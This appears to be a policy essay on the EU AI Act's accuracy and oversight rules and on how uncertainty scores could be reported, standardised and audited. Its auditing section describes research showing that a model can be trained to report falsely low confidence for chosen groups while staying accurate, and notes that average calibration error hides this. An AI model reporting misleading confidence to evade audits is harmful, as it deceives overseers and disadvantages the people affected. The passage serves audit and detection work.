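The European Commission's official text of Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy". Providers must declare that level, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. Frohnapfel and colleagues quote the Commission's request for technical standards, which defines accuracy as the system's capability to perform its task and distinguishes it from statistical accuracy. Under either meaning, the requirement does not oblige a provider to estimate whether a particular output is right.

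Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. Referring uncertain cases to a person could count as such a plan, but a provider may choose another.

Article 13 requires the instructions for deployers (the organisations using a system) to state the system's expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. "When appropriate", the instructions must also describe performance for "specific persons or groups of persons". Where applicable, they must help deployers interpret the output. If a system displays a confidence of 90%, the instructions should presumably explain what that number means. Article 13 does not oblige providers to show such scores, but it may affect which ones they choose to show.

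Article 14, on human oversight, comes closest to addressing individual outputs. The people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the risk of over-reliance, and decide "in any particular situation" to disregard or override the output. Someone who oversees thousands of outputs needs a way to pick out the doubtful ones, and an uncertainty score is an obvious option. But the article does not specify which tools to use, and it requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

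For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm each identification before the deployer acts on it, however certain the system is. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Annex IV lists the technical documentation that a provider must prepare for the authorities. This documentation includes the system's accuracy for specific people or groups, test logs, signed test reports and an explanation of why the chosen metrics suit the system.

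None of these four texts mentions uncertainty in outputs, confidence or calibration, and the 2026 regulation did not amend them. They also do not explain how to state the accuracy of a system that abstains. The model that is right in 95% of 10,000 cases is right in 98% of the 9,000 it answers after referring the hard ones, so a provider could declare 98% and leave out the 1,000 referrals. The Act's preamble discourages this by urging providers to communicate performance without misleading statements (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*), but the preamble's recitals are not binding.

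### The argument for individual performance

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act calls for information about how well a system performs on individual people. They base this on the phrase "specific persons" in Article 13 and Annex IV. They also argue that if models with similar overall accuracy disagree about someone, none of them can decide that person's case reliably. They therefore recommend that providers give deployers a tool to calculate the conflict ratio, the share of models that disagree with the majority, for each person the system assesses. They also recommend that deployers bring in a human when the ratio is high.

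Both provisions refer to "specific persons or groups of persons", but Frohnapfel and colleagues leave out the last four words when they quote the phrase. A provider could plausibly comply with the full wording by reporting accuracy for groups, such as patients over 60, which weakens the legal part of this argument. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) treats Annex IV as a requirement to report performance on subgroups. Kristof Meding is an author of both papers, so the two readings may differ less than they seem to.

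Qualifiers in both provisions weaken the argument further. Article 13 requires the information only "when appropriate". Annex IV omits those words from the passage on specific persons, but it requires all of its contents only "as applicable to the relevant AI system".

A "degree of accuracy" for one person requires many outputs about that person. A device that predicts a diabetic patient's blood sugar every five minutes produces 288 predictions a day to compare with measurements, but a per-person degree of accuracy makes little sense for a model that assesses a loan applicant once. The phrase "specific persons" in the Act can therefore have a real meaning without referring to single outputs.

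Frohnapfel and colleagues concede that the Act gives no criteria for choosing which individuals to assess, and that their proposal goes beyond deployers' current obligations. They also question whether a provider's tests on particular people would be relevant to the people a deployer later meets. Their summary presents individual-level performance information as a requirement, but in their detailed analysis they write more cautiously that performance information "might include" the individual level, which fits the Act's text better.

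Article 14 supports the proposal better than the phrase "specific persons" does, because people can hardly decide when to override a system if nothing distinguishes a doubtful output from a reliable one. But a provider could try to meet the requirement in other ways, such as training staff or having them review every output. No court has ruled on the question, since the requirements do not apply yet.

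A provider that wants to report uncertainty for individuals has to choose a measure. Frohnapfel and colleagues prefer the conflict ratio to other uncertainty estimates because a developer can obtain it for any kind of model by retraining, without further assumptions. They think it could therefore be practical even in an audit. But a deployer could not treat a ratio of zero as proof that an output is correct.

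### Uncertainty estimation as a means of compliance

Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024), in *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI*, take a different approach. They ask how uncertainty estimates could help a provider meet requirements that the Act already contains. They write about general-purpose models, such as large language models, but match their proposals to the articles on high-risk systems:

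| Requirement | Proposed use of uncertainty estimates | Limits they identify |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Detect probable errors | No guarantee under distribution shift |
| Data quality (Article 10) | Find poor training data | Needs further steps |
| Documentation (Article 11) | Report the method, calibration plots and errors | Developers may avoid these methods because of the computation |
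| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Log the confidence of each prediction | More data to store and interpret |
| Information and oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | Show users which outputs to doubt | More computation and energy |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Detect faults and unfamiliar inputs | More computation and energy |

Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova make a good case that uncertainty estimates would be useful for compliance. But they also propose that these estimates should become a required part of training and evaluation, which implies that the Act does not already require them.

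The dilemma in the paper's title concerns computation. The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, because it treats them as a possible systemic risk. If training one model takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations, training an ensemble of five would take 1.5 × 10²⁵ and could cross the threshold, even though the developer trained the extra models to make errors easier to detect.

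This may discourage developers from training ensembles of very large models, but it is a smaller obstacle to uncertainty estimation in general. Sampling several answers or asking a model to check its own answer takes computation during use, not training. A typical mammography classifier is not a general-purpose model, so the threshold would not apply to it.

### The choices behind an accuracy claim

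The meaning of a provider's published figures depends on decisions that the Act leaves open. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a program that labelled everyone healthy could roughly match that figure. They identify four choices behind such a claim: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and what level to accept.

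Each choice includes a judgement about harm. Plain accuracy gives a missed melanoma and a false alarm the same weight. If a provider combines several metrics into one score, outsiders will find it harder to see which errors the provider considered more important. The acceptable level of performance also depends on the system's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the app should outperform dermatologists if it replaces their check-ups, but that a lower level may be enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner.

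They discuss uncertainty mainly as error bars on a system's measured performance, but a provider faces the same four choices when it makes claims about its uncertainty scores. It must choose whether to report calibration error or AUROC, whether to average the results over everyone or list them by group, whether to test on one hospital's patients or several, and how many errors the threshold may let through. Readers who don't know these choices can learn little from a claim that a system "knows when it is uncertain".

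### Technical standards

The EU leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirement the standard covers. The standards are voluntary, so a provider can demonstrate compliance in another way. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that prEN 18229-2, the standard planned for accuracy and robustness, was still being drafted in January 2026. They expect it to set out how to select, measure and document metrics but not which errors are acceptable.

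A separate international project, ISO/IEC TS 25223, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, is to define terms, compare approaches and set requirements for every stage of a system's life. BSI, the British standards body, published the proposal for comment. The proposal argues that training data often cannot represent every situation a system will meet, and that good uncertainty estimates can improve monitoring while the system runs. It lists nine related standards and projects, on topics such as robustness and risk management, and notes that none considers uncertainty quantification in detail.

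The project is at an early stage. The committee registered it as new work (status 20.00) on 6 August 2024, according to ISO/IEC's project record (2024). DIN, the German standards body, says the project belongs to a joint working group on functional safety and AI. A finished specification would not give providers the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard, but they could still cite it in their documentation, because Annex IV requires providers that have not applied harmonised standards to list other relevant ones.

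In 2024, the German standards body DIN published DIN SPEC 92005, a specification on uncertainty quantification in machine learning. Its use is voluntary, and a DIN SPEC requires less consensus than a full DIN standard.

### Medical devices and aviation

In the United States, guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is not binding. Its draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, issued in January 2025, recommends that developers report performance with confidence intervals and by subgroup. These figures describe average performance, not the uncertainty of the output for a particular patient. The FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software came closer to addressing individual outputs by recommending alerts to clinicians about missing, corrupted or unexpected patient data. Such an alert gives a doctor a reason to doubt an output but doesn't provide a probability that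 it is wrong.

European aviation guidance has been more direct. A 2021 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency included the objective that a system should indicate how reliable its output is, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty. The paper is not binding either. Under the 2026 regulation, future EU aviation rules on AI safety components must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. Those requirements do not mention uncertainty estimates, so aviation regulators would have to add a requirement for them.

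### What an auditor would need

Most providers may assess their own compliance with the AI Act, while certain systems need an assessment by an outside body. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that outsiders often have limited access and resources. The documents in Annex IV would give an auditor a start, but test reports show only the tests that the provider chose to run. To check uncertainty scores independently, an auditor would need more:

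- The exact version of the model in use, the formula for the score, any later correction, and every threshold.
- Labelled cases that the provider has never seen, from the places and groups in which deployers use the system.
- Records of each score, whether the system answered or referred the case, and the eventual outcome.
- Enough information about people to compare groups.

With these, the auditor can run the usual tests of calibration and ranking quality, and compare answer rates and errors between groups. The group comparison can be a problem because data on ethnicity or health are sensitive. The 2026 regulation allows both deployers and providers to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it does not require them to look for bias.

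Auditors usually look for overconfidence, since it leads people to trust wrong outputs, but a provider can also overstate uncertainty. A lender that wanted to avoid customers from one district could have its system report low confidence for them. It could then decline to serve them or send them to a slow manual review, and this would look like caution. In 2025, Rabanser and colleagues showed that a developer can train a model to report low confidence for chosen inputs while keeping its accuracy high.

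Suppose the system reports 60% confidence for applicants from that district, but its predictions for them are correct 95% of the time. If they make up 5% of all applicants and everyone else's confidence is accurate, the deception adds only 0.05 × 35 = 1.75 percentage points to the average calibration error. An auditor who looked only at the average could easily miss it. A separate test of 400 applicants from the district would find about 380 correct predictions instead of the 240 implied by 60% confidence, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

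The test requires outcomes, which may not exist for people who were turned away. For example, nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. To tell false uncertainty from real uncertainty, an auditor would need older cases from before the refusals began, or a lender willing to approve a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse.

A well-calibrated system can still treat people unfairly. A provider could collect too little data on one group, which would make the model unreliable for that group and its low confidence accurate. The provider could also report calibrated scores but require a higher score before the system answers people in that group. An auditor can detect the first problem by comparing accuracy between groups, and the second by comparing the thresholds and how often the system answers people with the same score in each group.

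A dishonest provider could also show the auditor one model and use another. Rabanser and colleagues propose that the provider prove cryptographically that the reported confidence came from the model in use, without revealing the model. They combine this proof with a calibration test on reference cases, so the check can expose false uncertainty only if those cases include people like the ones affected.

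Under the 2026 regulation, authorities that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. But the Act does not explicitly require that documentation to include uncertainty scores, thresholds or answer rates. An equality body investigating the lender might therefore receive a complete file that does not show how often the system declined to answer, or for whom.
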